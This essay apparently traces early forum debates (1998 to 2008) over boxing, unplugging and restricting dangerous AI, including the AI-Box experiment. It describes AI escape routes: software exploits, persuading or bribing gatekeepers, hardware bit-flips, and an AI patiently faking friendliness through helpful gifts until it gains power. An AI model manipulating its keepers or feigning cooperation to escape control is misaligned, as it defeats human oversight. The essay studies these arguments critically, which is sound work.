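# How early AI risk forums answered proposals to box or unplug a dangerous AI

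## The forums, the proposals and the people who answered them

Containment means keeping a possibly dangerous AI system from doing harm by limiting what it can reach. Its best-known form is the "AI box", a computer with few or no connections to the outside world. From 1998 to about 2012, people repeatedly proposed boxes, off-switches and limits on research on four linked internet forums: the Extropians mailing list, the SL4 mailing list, the blog Overcoming Bias and the community site LessWrong. Regular members often answered with stock replies, which are answers repeated in nearly the same form whenever a proposal comes up, often as just a link. They later wrote their answers into essays, FAQs and wiki pages. It is worth finding out whether the stock replies were right, and whether they made people think harder about containment or stop thinking about it.

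### Four forums, many of the same people

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, as the Extropian community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement. Extropians were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The Observer (1995) reported that they included programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog, dates the launch of the institute's email list to 1991.

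*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable copy of the archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or some 45 messages a day. The notable members it names include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who is central to most of what follows. In May 1998 More announced, in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, that the list would split into an open one and a "Select" one for current institute members. That September the novelist Vernor Vinge joined a long argument there about the singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future impossible for us to predict. A selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves fifteen posts from the argument, including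 two by Yudkowsky, who was then about nineteen.

Most people on these lists wanted advanced technology soon, so anyone who proposed forbidding a line of research started at a disadvantage. Max More later devised the Proactionary Principle in opposition to what he called, in a comment at Roots of Progress, the "disastrous precautionary principle".

In April 1999 Yudkowsky, who wanted the singularity sooner than most, set up a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people working to bring it about as fast as possible. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the post containing the charter, calls the Extropians list the new list's parent and gives three recurring complaints about it: too little practical discussion, too few people with resources and too many low-quality posts. Yudkowsky would approve each member himself. The charter barred discussion of whether a future is desirable in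 principle and sent anyone who wanted that debate back to the Extropians. None of the new list's eleven subject tags, which included business ideas, publicity and requests for web space, was for safety.

SL4, a mailing list, came next and lasted. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. The name is short for "shock level 4". A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, traces it to posts in which Yudkowsky argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know; the new list was for the most shocking material. Yudkowsky, who ran the list, explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) that it was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and that it usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the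 basics". A newcomer with a fresh idea about locking up an AI might therefore find that the moderator already considered it basic.

None of these accounts includes a count of SL4's subscribers. According to SL4's web page for the list's chat room, a dozen or more people were there at any time, and the room, unlike the mailing list, was "sometimes newbie-friendly". The room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's chat room, and there was considerable overlap between the two groups, according to the page.

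Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human thinking, in November 2006. One reader, nameandnature (2008), knew it as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The *Timeline* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, at least four of whom (Bostrom, Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky) had been on the Extropians mailing list. On a blog, unlike a mailing list, a few authors set the subjects, so a reader with a containment proposal had to raise it in a comment on someone else's post.

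LessWrong followed in early 2009, when Yudkowsky used his Overcoming Bias posts as seed material for a site where any registered user could write. A test version was live by 26 February, posting opened on 5 March, and the site had a wiki a week later. *My Recollection* recounts moving through all four places in order, beginning in the late 1990s. Several of the people who answered the proposals took the same path. By 2010 a regular might have been reading proposals for sealed computers for twelve years, each from someone who had only just thought of the idea.

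### What newcomers proposed

The proposals came in three kinds, and one of the three has a variant that needs its own name.

Boxing means keeping an AI on an isolated computer with few or no channels to the outside. A newcomer would write something like "Run it on a machine with no network connection and only let it talk to us through a text screen." The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the AI through that screen and has the power to let it out. A variant, the oracle AI, is a system meant only to answer questions, such as how to cure cancer, and never to act. The two ideas often went together, but a box limits the machine's channels to the world, while an oracle design limits its job. Someone could in principle build an oracle with a full internet connection for looking things up.

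The off-switch proposal acts only after the trouble has begun: "If it starts misbehaving, pull the plug." It is the easiest of the three to set up, but it depends on the most conditions. Someone has to notice the misbehaviour in time, the plug has to be within reach, and the people in charge have to be willing to pull it.

Other proposals called for governments to license the research itself, or ban it until people knew what they were doing. These restrictions apply to people, so they raise questions of politics and enforcement, and an AI's ability to outwit people hardly matters unless the restrictions fail. All of these kinds of proposal count as restriction-based safety because they limit what an AI can do, or who may build one, and do not depend on the AI having good intentions.

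### What the regulars came to believe

Most regulars came to hold the opposite view, that the safety of an AI much smarter than its keepers has to come from its goals. They reasoned roughly that a restraint works only against the escape routes its designers thought of, and a mind far more capable than the designers (a superintelligence, or "SI" in the old threads) will think of others. Persuasion is always one possible route, because an AI is useful only if somebody reads its output, and the output can persuade whoever reads it. Since nobody can count on the restraints, the AI had better not want to do harm in the first place. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose own goals make it benevolent. He developed the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and argued the point about persuasion by staging the AI-Box experiment, a role-play in which he played the AI.

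"Most" is an impression, since nobody polled the lists. The memoirist remembers the central question on SL4 as whether advanced AI was safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it was dangerous. The memoirist was "eventually convinced", but adds that some people never were. Hanson, as regular a participant as anyone, doubted the premise. He could accept that machines would overtake people at one task after another, but not that a single machine would go within weeks from weaker than one person to strong enough to take over the world. He was still saying so in 2014, in a passage quoted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry on a wiki hostile to Yudkowsky. If Hanson is right, the AI's keepers would have a long period when it is not much smarter than they are, and restraints look much better during that period.

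An SL4 exchange from December 2001 contains both the case for Friendliness and a sharp objection to it. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote that the institute was trying to build a "seed mind" with a low risk of being unFriendly. He argued that the mind would then choose what to grow into, and that if it stayed Friendly, it would not choose to become something not worth the risk. He saw the alternative as waiting for another organisation to release a more dangerous mind, by design or by accident, and he called the idea of never building one "almost certainly a fantasy".

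Jeff Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, answered that this looked tautological. It does, at least as Atkins phrased it. "Friendly" means harmless, so saying that a mind that stays Friendly is harmless gives no reason to think anyone can build such a mind or that it will stay Friendly. People who proposed boxes had to explain how a box would hold against something smarter than its builders. Bone was in effect asking the same question about Friendliness, which he took to be one more attempt to constrain a superior mind. Atkins denied this, saying the mind would decide for itself what it wanted to do. A system's own goals are different from constraints imposed on it, but that distinction does not help anyone work out how to install the goals.

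Bone also opposed restriction. He wrote that he would "never suggest" leaving the AI unbuilt and that superhuman AI could not come fast enough for him. He called the institute's plan the best shot available. He and Atkins disagreed about whether Friendliness made sense, but both ruled out not building the AI. The only argument either gave for this in that exchange was Atkins's remark that somebody else would build it.

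### Why the Singularity Institute answered so often

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grew out of the lists. In September 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the Extropians who had founded organisations like theirs, how many people were involved and where the first money came from. By July 2000 he had co-founded the Institute. It was tiny for years; the hostile wiki entry calls it "practically a one-man show" until 2008 or 2009, with Yudkowsky as the only full-time employee and his name on every publication. The entry is unreliable on details (it dates LessWrong to 2008), but nothing in the other accounts suggests a large staff.

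This is largely why so many replies came from the same few people. Yudkowsky ran SL4, was a main author on Overcoming Bias and founded LessWrong, so proposals posted in any of those places reached him. He and his colleagues also had a stake in the answer, because their institute existed to work on Friendly AI and would have been much less needed if a sealed room or a power switch were enough. This does not make their replies wrong. People who have spent years on a problem are the least likely to notice when a quick fix works, but they usually know why one fails.

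The institute also drew people from the forums. It hosted fifteen LessWrong members in a house in Santa Clara for the summer of 2009, as Salamon (2009) recalled in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, a recruiting notice on LessWrong that another member copied to SL4. Some of the regulars who answered newcomers in later years were therefore past or future guests of the institute, and an outsider reading a thread could not always tell which regulars these were.

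### Silence, replies and scores

On a mailing list, a weak idea gets either a reply or silence. Replying takes some effort, and a reply has to contain at least a sentence of reasoning. Silence is ambiguous, since it can mean that the idea was bad or dull, or that everyone was busy. In his 1999 charter, Yudkowsky recommended silence, telling members not to feel obliged to respond and "especially" not to feel obliged to argue. A moderator could also step in, but that was one person's decision, and people could see who had made it.

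LessWrong added a score to each post and comment, equal to upvotes minus downvotes, and gave each user a running total called karma. In a discussion before the launch, preserved under *Any chance of supporting OpenID for logging in?*, one of the site's planners mentioned borrowing karma thresholds from the website Hacker News. He also told a persistent critic on Overcoming Bias that he looked forward to downvoting the critic's comments "instead of deleting them".

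In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay published in April 2009, weeks after the site opened, Yudkowsky urged members to downvote freely. He blamed the decay of online communities on their reluctance to defend themselves against fools. He had seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little, and he said that members of this site would have to trust themselves. If they wanted to downvote a comment as low-quality but worried that they merely disagreed with its conclusion, he advised them to go ahead, because nine times out of ten the comment really is low-quality.

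He offered the nine in ten as a bet and had no data for it. If voters followed the advice, an old score of minus five on a containment proposal mixes two judgements, that the comment was badly argued and that its conclusion was wrong, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed. Downvotes are anonymous, come without reasons and are easier to give than a reply. The author sees the score, as does everyone who later opens the thread and considers posting something similar.

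### What the archives leave out

The archives preserve replies in full, usually with the date and hour, so anyone can still check who proposed a box in 1998 and how people responded. Reading the archives in bulk is harder. As late as August 2021, Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay someone to put the SL4 archive into a single readable file.

The record has gaps. According to a commenter on the interactive version, the current Extropians archive starts about a year and a half after the old one ends. The Singularitarian list treated its messages as semi-confidential by default. The remark about downvoting implies that moderators of Overcoming Bias deleted some comments, so readers today can't tell whether a proposal missing from 2008 was deleted or never made.

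People who read the lists but never posted are a bigger gap, because an archive does not reveal them. The lists had plenty of these readers. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) told prospective members that anyone working towards the singularity could join even if they saw no reason to post for the next five years. Even a list's owner could be unaware of them. Wei Dai, who ran a neighbouring list on the theory that all possible universes exist, reported in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he learned only after the Singularity Institute invited him to a workshop that many people at the institute had been following his list for years.

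The best evidence on whether stock replies stifled discussion would come from people who read them and never posted, but those people left no record. A student in 2009 might have had an idea for a better box, searched the forum, found a curt answer to a cruder version that had been voted down to minus eight, and gone to work on something else. Another student might have read the same answer, seen that it was correct, and saved herself a year.

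## Two mailing-list threads on jailing an AI, 1998 and 2001

On 9 December 1998 Brian Atkins asked the Extropians list whether it had ever discussed how to contain an AI securely, and suggested a superintelligence as the example, "for kicks". Many people there seemed to believe that an AI would break out whatever anyone did, which he found "a little far-fetched". So the standard answer was already circulating more than a year before SL4 opened. Atkins had seen the conclusion without the arguments for it, and two people sent him their reasons that afternoon.

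### Yudkowsky's four reasons

Yudkowsky (1998) began with software. He wrote that Sun Microsystems had designed the programming language Java for security above all else and had still had to announce a flaw in it. He couldn't recall whether an AI could have escaped through that flaw, but he argued that even a language designed for security was not safe enough "to bet the planet on".

His next reason was persuasion. The human brain devotes much of its complexity to persuasion, and its defences are tuned to the ways other humans attack, which leaves gaps elsewhere. A superintelligence that fully understood this could probably control people like puppets. It would need only one person to make a small opening, which it could then widen by other means.

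Yudkowsky also worried about hardware. Attackers already knew how to use radiation to flip bits in a hardened chip and then exploit the faulty arithmetic. He guessed that a sufficiently intelligent AI might find usable patterns in low-level physics that looks chaotic to people, so even perfect software might not contain it.

Finally, security would slow the AI down. He estimated that Java ran about ten times slower than C++, and that running it on simulated hardware for extra safety would bring the total slowdown to about a thousandfold. Less scrupulous groups would then have an AI ten years earlier. (A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that computers double in speed every year. At one doubling every eighteen months, the lead would be fifteen years.) Keeping the AI off networks of computers would slow it by a further factor of thousands or millions.

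He conceded that "no matter what you do" might be too strong, and that there might be a 5% chance of nothing going wrong. He asked whether anybody on the list was that desperate.

Whether a 5% chance is desperate depends on the alternative, which he didn't name. A box that fails nineteen times in twenty is a terrible plan compared with never building the AI, but it looks like a small improvement over building the same AI without a box, because an AI that breaks out leaves people roughly where they would have been anyway. Slowdown is the only one of his reasons that could make a box worse than no box, since it lets somebody who doesn't use one take the lead. Insecure software, gullible people and leaky hardware show that a box may fail, but they don't show that nobody should build one.

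Yudkowsky himself later insisted on comparing risks this way. In a 2001 thread called "Keeping AI at bay", he criticised people who treat a 60% existential risk and a 20% one as identical disasters. By then he was using the point about rivals to argue against slowing AI down at all. He had explained why slowing down increases risk, and he told his correspondent to explain in at least as much detail why it reduces risk.

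### Brown's list and Atkins's sealed building

Another subscriber, Billy Brown (1998), posted his own list 37 minutes after Yudkowsky. He agreed about software, arguing that nobody had ever fully contained even human-written programs, that a superintelligence would need faster machines and much more complex programs, and that it would be a sneakier programmer than any human hacker.

Brown then supposed that someone had built a perfect sandbox, and considered the people around it. Somebody would have to talk to the AI to have any idea what it was like. The AI could persuade that person to release it, offer a bribe, or give away valuable programs that contained "seeds of itself". It could also argue in court that it was a person and that its owners were keeping it as a slave. Brown thought this was true, and that the AI would probably win if it acted as its own lawyer. It could also talk to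 reporters.

Brown cared less about any one item than about having thought of them all in fifteen minutes, and he asked what something with an IQ of 1,000, or 1,000,000, would think of. That is a good answer to anyone who plans to close the known holes one by one and then call the box safe. It doesn't prove that there is always another hole, because intelligence helps an AI escape only if a way out exists. Brown was also attacking a box that nobody had yet described.

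Within the hour, Atkins (1998) described a scenario in which a large corporation builds a "slave SI AI" to take down its business rivals. The corporation keeps the machine in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet and all other computers, with very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. He thought these measures should hold it, barring "wild physics discoveries" or the sort of plot device seen on television.

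The proposal was better than it may look, because it relied on the building rather than the program for security. A flaw in Java would let the AI take over the rest of its own computer, but it would get no further because no cable led out of the room. The proposal dismissed the worry about hardware in a parenthesis about physics, perhaps too easily. The remaining risks were the staff and whatever the corporation planned to do with the AI's work.

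Brown first pointed Atkins back to Yudkowsky's four reasons, which Yudkowsky had written before anyone mentioned a sealed building. He then asked whether the AI would write programs that no human could understand, to run on computers outside the vault, design machines for the company to build, or give advice on politics and economics for people to follow. He wrote that anything a superintelligence sent out of the vault would be a trap that could free it, destroy its keepers, or both.

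I find no stronger argument in the thread, a reader might say, and it gets by without any claim about puppet strings.

 

Atkins's corporation wanted to use the AI to beat its rivals, so it would have to carry the AI's plans out of the building and act on them. A vault limits how the output leaves, but not what happens once people use it.

Brown overstated the point, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It would be hard to hide a trap in a mathematical proof that a simple program has verified line by line, and a cautious company could ask only for answers of that kind. It would give up most of the profit, which is a serious cost but a different objection from Brown's. Brown also wrote that if the AI was "merely Transhuman" its owners might get something useful. Atkins's building could then hold an AI somewhat smarter than its keepers. Brown gave this possibility only one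 sentence, but if Hanson was right that machines would overtake people gradually, a sealed building might be worth having for years.

Atkins later changed sides, and three years after asking his question he was on SL4 making the Singularity Institute's case for Friendly AI. It is unclear from the thread whether these replies or something later persuaded him. Others continued to make his proposal. In July 2002 Yudkowsky remarked that some people would still argue for a larger "box" in the form of a sealed lab. He expected the question to become moot if someone could clearly show that humans cannot keep the AI in, which his AI-Box experiment was meant to do.

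### Which of the reasons need a superintelligence

Atkins had chosen a superintelligence for fun, and both people who replied accepted that premise. Some of their reasons would also have applied to a much less intelligent machine.

The argument from slowdown doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. It applies to any program that a careful developer runs under heavy security and a careless one doesn't. It does depend on how much security slows the program, and the numbers no longer hold. Modern processors run virtual machines at close to full speed, and unplugging a network cable takes away no computing power unless the AI has to be spread over many sites. Yudkowsky thought it might have to be, and a year later he named distributed.net, a project that pooled volunteers' computers, as a likely place for the first transhuman AI to run. For an AI that fits in one building, the main drawback of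 security is that the owner has to give up some uses of the AI.

Everyone also has to deal with flawed software. Human hackers find holes in it all the time, so an AI would only have to be about as good as a good hacker to escape, though more intelligence would raise its odds.

Persuasion is harder to classify because Yudkowsky and Brown meant different things by it. Brown meant bribery and sympathy, which work for ordinary human prisoners and which an AI could also use if it had something valuable to offer. Yudkowsky meant controlling people like puppets, which would require a mind that understands human psychology far better than any human does. His only evidence of what such a mind could do was the observation that people are easy to fool.

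The gap between the evidence and the claim was widest on hardware. In the attacks he cited, people shone radiation on a chip from outside, whereas a boxed AI would have only its own program to work with. Part of the worry has still turned out to be sound, because an ordinary program can flip bits in memory it has no permission to touch by reading neighbouring memory very fast, an effect called Rowhammer. But getting a signal out of a sealed building by exploiting patterns in physics that nobody else can see would be much harder than corrupting the memory of one's own computer. It would require both a superintelligence and the existence of such patterns.

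If the AI were about as clever as its keepers, Atkins's company would face bugs, corruptible employees and impatient managers. Banks face all of these and cope, imperfectly. The argument that jailing would fail "no matter what you do" assumes a much smarter AI, and depends mostly on what that AI could get people to do.

### "The correct thing to do is to let the AI out"

A year later, on the same list, Ken Clements reported that he and others had found a way around every method they could think of to prevent runaway AI. On 13 December 1999 Yudkowsky replied that the problem looks worse the smarter you are.

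He described a fight that he thought might be fair. The AI is a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence. It runs inside a Java program on an isolated Linux computer, and its only output is text on a screen. He starts out absolutely determined not to release it, watches his own thinking for anything peculiar, and stands ready to smash the machine with a sledgehammer. The AI would have to influence him in steps too small to notice, until he lost the will to destroy it before he realised that he was losing it. He thought he would lose eventually if he kept talking and never used the sledgehammer, and that he would have no chance against a "Power", his word for something far beyond that level.

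Then he wrote that in real life there would be no fight. He would let the AI out immediately, "because I'm its friend", and he thought anyone with enough self-awareness to resist it would do the same. He believed that letting it out was the correct thing to do, and that anyone who didn't just smash the box would probably be reasonable enough to see that.

This undercuts the example. If releasing the AI is correct, a gatekeeper who hears the case and agrees has made a good decision and has not been manipulated. Someone who thinks release would be a disaster learns little from Yudkowsky's willingness to do it, except that Yudkowsky should not be the gatekeeper. He mentioned "fairly deep reasons" for his prediction about other people but did not give them. Release could be correct only if an AI that nobody had designed to be benevolent was likely to behave well anyway, or if the potential gains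 justified the risk.

The idea that an AI needs designed goals to be safe came later, at least in writing. In October 2000 Yudkowsky mentioned that the "Friendly AI" section of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, was not yet published. He was then discussing it with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected a Friendly AI to grow slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that it would rise very rapidly, or at least that it made sense to overdesign for that case. A draft for comment followed in April 2001 and the finished text in June, two and a half years after he gave his four reasons against boxes.

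The argument against boxes didn't begin as a defence of Friendly AI or of the Singularity Institute, which did not exist in 1998. The institute later had a stake in boxes failing, but Yudkowsky believed that they would fail before it was founded.

The same dates pose a problem for the later doctrine. In 1999 he combined the claim that boxes don't hold with advice to let the AI out, and by 2001 with advice to design its goals with great care. The claim can't favour one piece of advice over the other. The later advice also needs the premise that an AI's goals will not be good unless somebody makes them good, and no list of security holes supports that. Nothing in the 1998 thread gives a reason to think Friendliness is either necessary or possible.

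The new premise also strengthens the case for a box. Boxing an AI that would probably behave well if free insults a friend and wastes time, but if a free AI with slightly wrong goals would be a catastrophe, even an unreliable box looks attractive as a second line of defence. The 1998 reasons were about relying on a box alone to protect the planet, and they mostly didn't cover a box around an AI that its designers had already tried to make safe.

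### The giant space heater

In October 2000 James Rogers argued on the Extropians list for a "controlled and reasonably safe deployment scheme". An AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else, he wrote, so its makers could put hard limits on its resources until they had contingency plans. He argued that even a limited AI would be extraordinarily useful and could help raise the money to get people off the planet. He wanted to be watching from a very safe distance before anyone removed the limits.

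Dan Fabulich (2000) answered that nobody could contain an AI "markedly smarter than we are". He made light of scenarios in which it escapes by hacking with an LED and a ballpoint pen, and emphasized persuasion instead, especially of the public. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for ever while it begged for even a little monitored access, perhaps just a web browser. If its makers gave it no means of communication, he argued, they would have built "a giant space heater" and might as well terminate it.

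The space heater comparison rules out only a box with no output. A box with some output might still work, since its keepers can choose how much to let through and what kind. Fabulich also answered a different proposal from the one Rogers had made. Rogers wanted to ration the AI's resources, presumably so that it would not become markedly smarter than people while the limits were on, but Fabulich began with an AI that already was. He could have made a relevant objection by arguing that rationing would fail, either because someone would relax the limits for profit or because even a rationed AI would be too clever. Instead, he used a ready-made argument against boxing.

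### Wales's jail and Feynman's five visitors

In June 2001 Jimmy Wales, in all likelihood the man who co-founded Wikipedia that year, described another jail in an SL4 thread called "Effective(?) AI Jail". In his scenario, a superintelligence is in a box, and nobody is sure whether it is Friendly or unFriendly. "Eli", meaning Yudkowsky, has done his best to make it Friendly but may have made a mistake. Wales goes in to talk to it for thirty minutes with a gun and no key, and types a threat to put eleven rounds through its CPU.

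Wales's jail is better than the gun suggests, for two reasons. Wales talks to the AI but has no power to open the door, so he cannot release it however charming it is. In Yudkowsky's 1999 example, the same man talked to the AI and could release it. Wales also proposed the jail for an AI that somebody had already tried to make Friendly, as a check on Friendly AI, which he did not oppose.

Carl Feynman, another member of the list, replied on 15 June. He granted that keeping the AI in is easy if the aim is never to let it out. But he said an effective jail must also be able to release its prisoner, and he asked when that should happen.

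He answered with a story in which the AI's keepers send in five visitors, one at a time. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that reconciles her with her estranged husband. The third brings out a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The fourth has spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks for its freedom, and it seems very nice throughout.

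The visitors make the requests. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to have the AI run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to correspond with it about more theorems. The spiritual leader's followers plan to hold a peaceful vigil on the keepers' lawn until they can consult it too. The fifth visitor, a pharmacologist, wants to give it a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and a supply of mentally ill patients so it can develop more drugs.

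Feynman then asked what the keepers would do and, if they refused, what their board of directors would do, or the system administrator who had walked off with a backup tape, or the crowd, or the government. In his scenario, somebody gives in, and soon the AI controls billions of dollars and has a worldwide reputation, the trust of thousands of people, an organised following, and a squad of people with "heavily rebuilt brains", presumably the pharmacologist's patients. All is well if the AI stays nice, but nobody can do anything about it if it doesn't.

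He pointed out that the story contains no "spooky mental control". He believed such control was possible, but left it out because he knew others on the list disagreed. This improved on the 1998 thread, because a sceptic could dismiss puppet strings as science fiction but would find it harder to deny that people want money, cures and happy marriages, or that they lobby for them. It also improved on Fabulich's version, in which the AI begs and the public takes pity, because begging at least warns the AI's keepers.

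Feynman's story implies, though he didn't spell it out, that the keepers can't use the visits to distinguish a Friendly AI from a patient unFriendly one. Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that the AI is Friendly or unFriendly. A Friendly AI would help all five visitors, and so would an unFriendly one that wanted to get out and was patient enough to wait. Since both would act the same way, the keepers should still be at fifty-fifty after the five visits, and after five hundred more. Meanwhile, the public grows more certain with every cure that the AI is Friendly. The jail still has some value, because it catches an AI that is hostile and clumsy.

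Wales's gun is also a weak safeguard in this story. Before the first visit, shooting the machine would mean losing only the machine, but that is when there is least reason to shoot it. After the fifth, it would mean losing every cure still to come, and the board is unlikely to let a man with a pistol near the machine.

Still, the story assumes that every visitor leaves with something of great value and that the public finds out. Atkins's corporation would have kept its AI secret, which would have prevented the crowd on the lawn but probably not pressure from the board. Feynman also treated five very different requests as one. Letting the AI exchange letters with a mathematician about theorems is a small step from the visits already under way, but giving it a brain scanner and patients is an enormous one. Keepers could agree to the first and refuse the second for years, though whether they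 would depends on their institutions. Governments do guard some valuable and dangerous things for decades, such as weapons-grade uranium, but they don't face pressure from people whose relatives it could cure.

The keepers in the story also waste the time they gain by jailing the AI. They learn about it only by talking to it and seeing what it gives them, and nobody studies how it works. A jail that held for just a few years could be valuable if somebody used those years to study the AI.

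Feynman's moral was that people should build the AI Friendly, not "build it any old how, and then try to keep it in jail". Wales had not proposed that, since his box was for an AI that Yudkowsky had already done his best with. The story does show that a jail is temporary when enough people outside want to talk to the prisoner, so the AI's makers have to settle the question of its goals some other way. This is a strong reason not to rely on a jail alone, but a weak objection to using one while the AI is being checked.

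### The "adversarial attitude"

On the same day, 15 June 2001, the Singularity Institute formally launched *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the full statement of its alternative. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. He added that it is "conservative" to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force. This is a sensible planning assumption and more modest than the claim that every box fails, and a designer who adopts it may still want a box.

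In a later passage, headed "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude", he explained why he thought restraint was the wrong place to start. He began with old stories about wishes. In some, a resentful djinn obeys the letter of a command but twists its meaning. In others, a golem, a made creature, bears no ill will but misunderstands, and digs a ditch ten miles long. He argued that people carry these stories over to AI and worry about it as they would about a human who might rebel. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, and he criticized people for piling up safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had begun to go wrong.

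Yudkowsky proposed "unity of will" in place of control. A person who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about misreading the decision as an order to pave the street over, because the same mind forms the wish and understands it. A programmer should therefore work out what in her own mind produced the wish and build that into the AI, rather than give it a carefully worded command. The AI would then arrive at the same wishes itself. He added that the AI should be modelled on an idealised, altruistic version of the programmer, because the real one makes mistakes.

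He also gave a technical reason. The AI he had in mind would rewrite its own code, so a restraint added from outside would last only until the AI revised that part of itself. A safety feature would last only if the AI would restore it after someone deleted it.

He still supported safeguards. He contrasted the "adversarial paranoid" with the "professional paranoid", who expects things to fail without imagining an enemy. He argued that a Friendly AI should agree that safeguards are necessary and help build them, because a programming error or a bit flipped by radiation might turn it into something it would regard as unFriendly. Flipped bits, which in 1998 had been a way for an AI to get out of its box, were now a reason for an AI to want protection against its own failure. The book also has sections on layered mistake detection and on a hardware "flight recorder".

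By this standard, Wales's jail was half right. He wanted protection in case a well-meant design contained a mistake, and a Friendly AI should have agreed and gone in willingly. The threat to shoot it, however, reflects the adversarial attitude. It assumes that the AI fears for its life, and Yudkowsky argued elsewhere in the book that selfishness is a product of evolution that an AI need not share. The threat could still work, because an AI with any goal has some reason to avoid being destroyed, which would stop it from pursuing that goal.

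The weak point is the word "already". An AI that stops wanting to be Friendly has won only if nothing outside it can stop it, and that claim was in dispute in 1998. The 2001 doctrine, including its urgency, therefore rests on the older argument about boxes, which is strong for a superintelligence but much weaker for an early system that a programmer can still halt and repair. The AI's cooperation also doesn't settle whether the design worked, because a patient unFriendly AI would help with the safeguards too, for the same reason that Feynman's prisoner might have helped its visitors.

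Yudkowsky joked that a programmer who starts to think in terms of "controlling" the AI loses her "Friendship programmer's license", implying that anyone who wanted control had not understood the subject. When he circulated the draft in April, he asked people to check its indexed FAQ before they sent comments, since he had already heard quite a few of them. He drew the finished book's FAQ from years of questions on mailing lists. In the preface, he admitted that the answers might not be complete, but promised that a reader would at least learn "that someone has thought about it".

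## The AI-Box experiment as an answer to sceptics, 2002 to 2008

In March 2002, nine months after he finished that FAQ, Yudkowsky offered to act out the argument about persuasion over a text-only chat channel. He would play a boxed AI, and somebody who thought the box would hold would play the gatekeeper. In his 1999 example, he had instead cast himself as the man with the sledgehammer.

On 6 July, Yudkowsky summed up the results of two games for the SL4 list, whose members had already read them, and linked to a suggested set of rules. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) began with a short dialogue and asked whether it sounded familiar. The first speaker suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but a transhuman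 one would talk its keepers into releasing it, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker can't imagine any words that would change his mind, and says he can always say no. The second then proposes the experiment and promises him $10 if he holds out.

### The claim he wanted to refute

Michael Wiik, another SL4 member, called the experiment ridiculous and asked what it would prove. Yudkowsky answered on 7 July that various people planned to build an AI and "not let it out until it convinces us that it's Friendly". He had told them that the AI could hack into the minds of the people around it, whatever digital or physical precautions they took. They said they couldn't imagine how even a transhuman AI could win them over against their will, and he meant the experiment to prove them wrong.

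The plan he was answering is easier to attack than most earlier boxes. Its keepers intend to release the AI once it has convinced them, so they have already agreed to judge it by what it tells them, and a persuasive AI can get out under their own rules. The plan also depends on one person's resolve in a way that Atkins's and Wales's plans do not, because Atkins's corporation never meant to release its AI and Wales had no key when he went in to talk to his.

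Even before anyone played the game, sceptics had weak grounds for confidence that no argument could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), an essay about attempting problems that look hopeless, Yudkowsky wrote that people who can't think of an argument that would convince them have only run a mental search that hasn't found one yet. This is plainly right, since anyone who could already name such an argument would probably have been convinced by it. But a failed search doesn't show that such an argument exists either, so a demonstration was worth trying.

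### The rules

The only rules the players agreed on before the two games of 2002 were that they would talk for at least two hours and keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to try the experiment.

Under the protocol, the players announce the game and the payment on a public forum and meet in a private chat channel. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking him into typing "You are out" doesn't count, nor does getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player can't offer real money or send anyone to coerce him. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays him the agreed sum. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both consent.

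The gatekeeper may drop out of character, and may refuse to be convinced with or without a reason. But he has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, and can't turn away from the screen. He also can't stall by making demands that nobody could meet in a game. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one, and if he asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed.

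Some of the rules favour the AI. The AI player decides the result of every test, so the gatekeeper can't declare that the cure killed the patients. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what he sees. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. This builds a disputed claim into the rules, and it matters because gatekeepers who can check an AI's work themselves are in a much stronger position. The gatekeeper must also be the only person able to release the AI, and must have every right to do so. He can't threaten to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time is up. Wales's jail would have broken both of these rules, because the visitor had no key and was armed.

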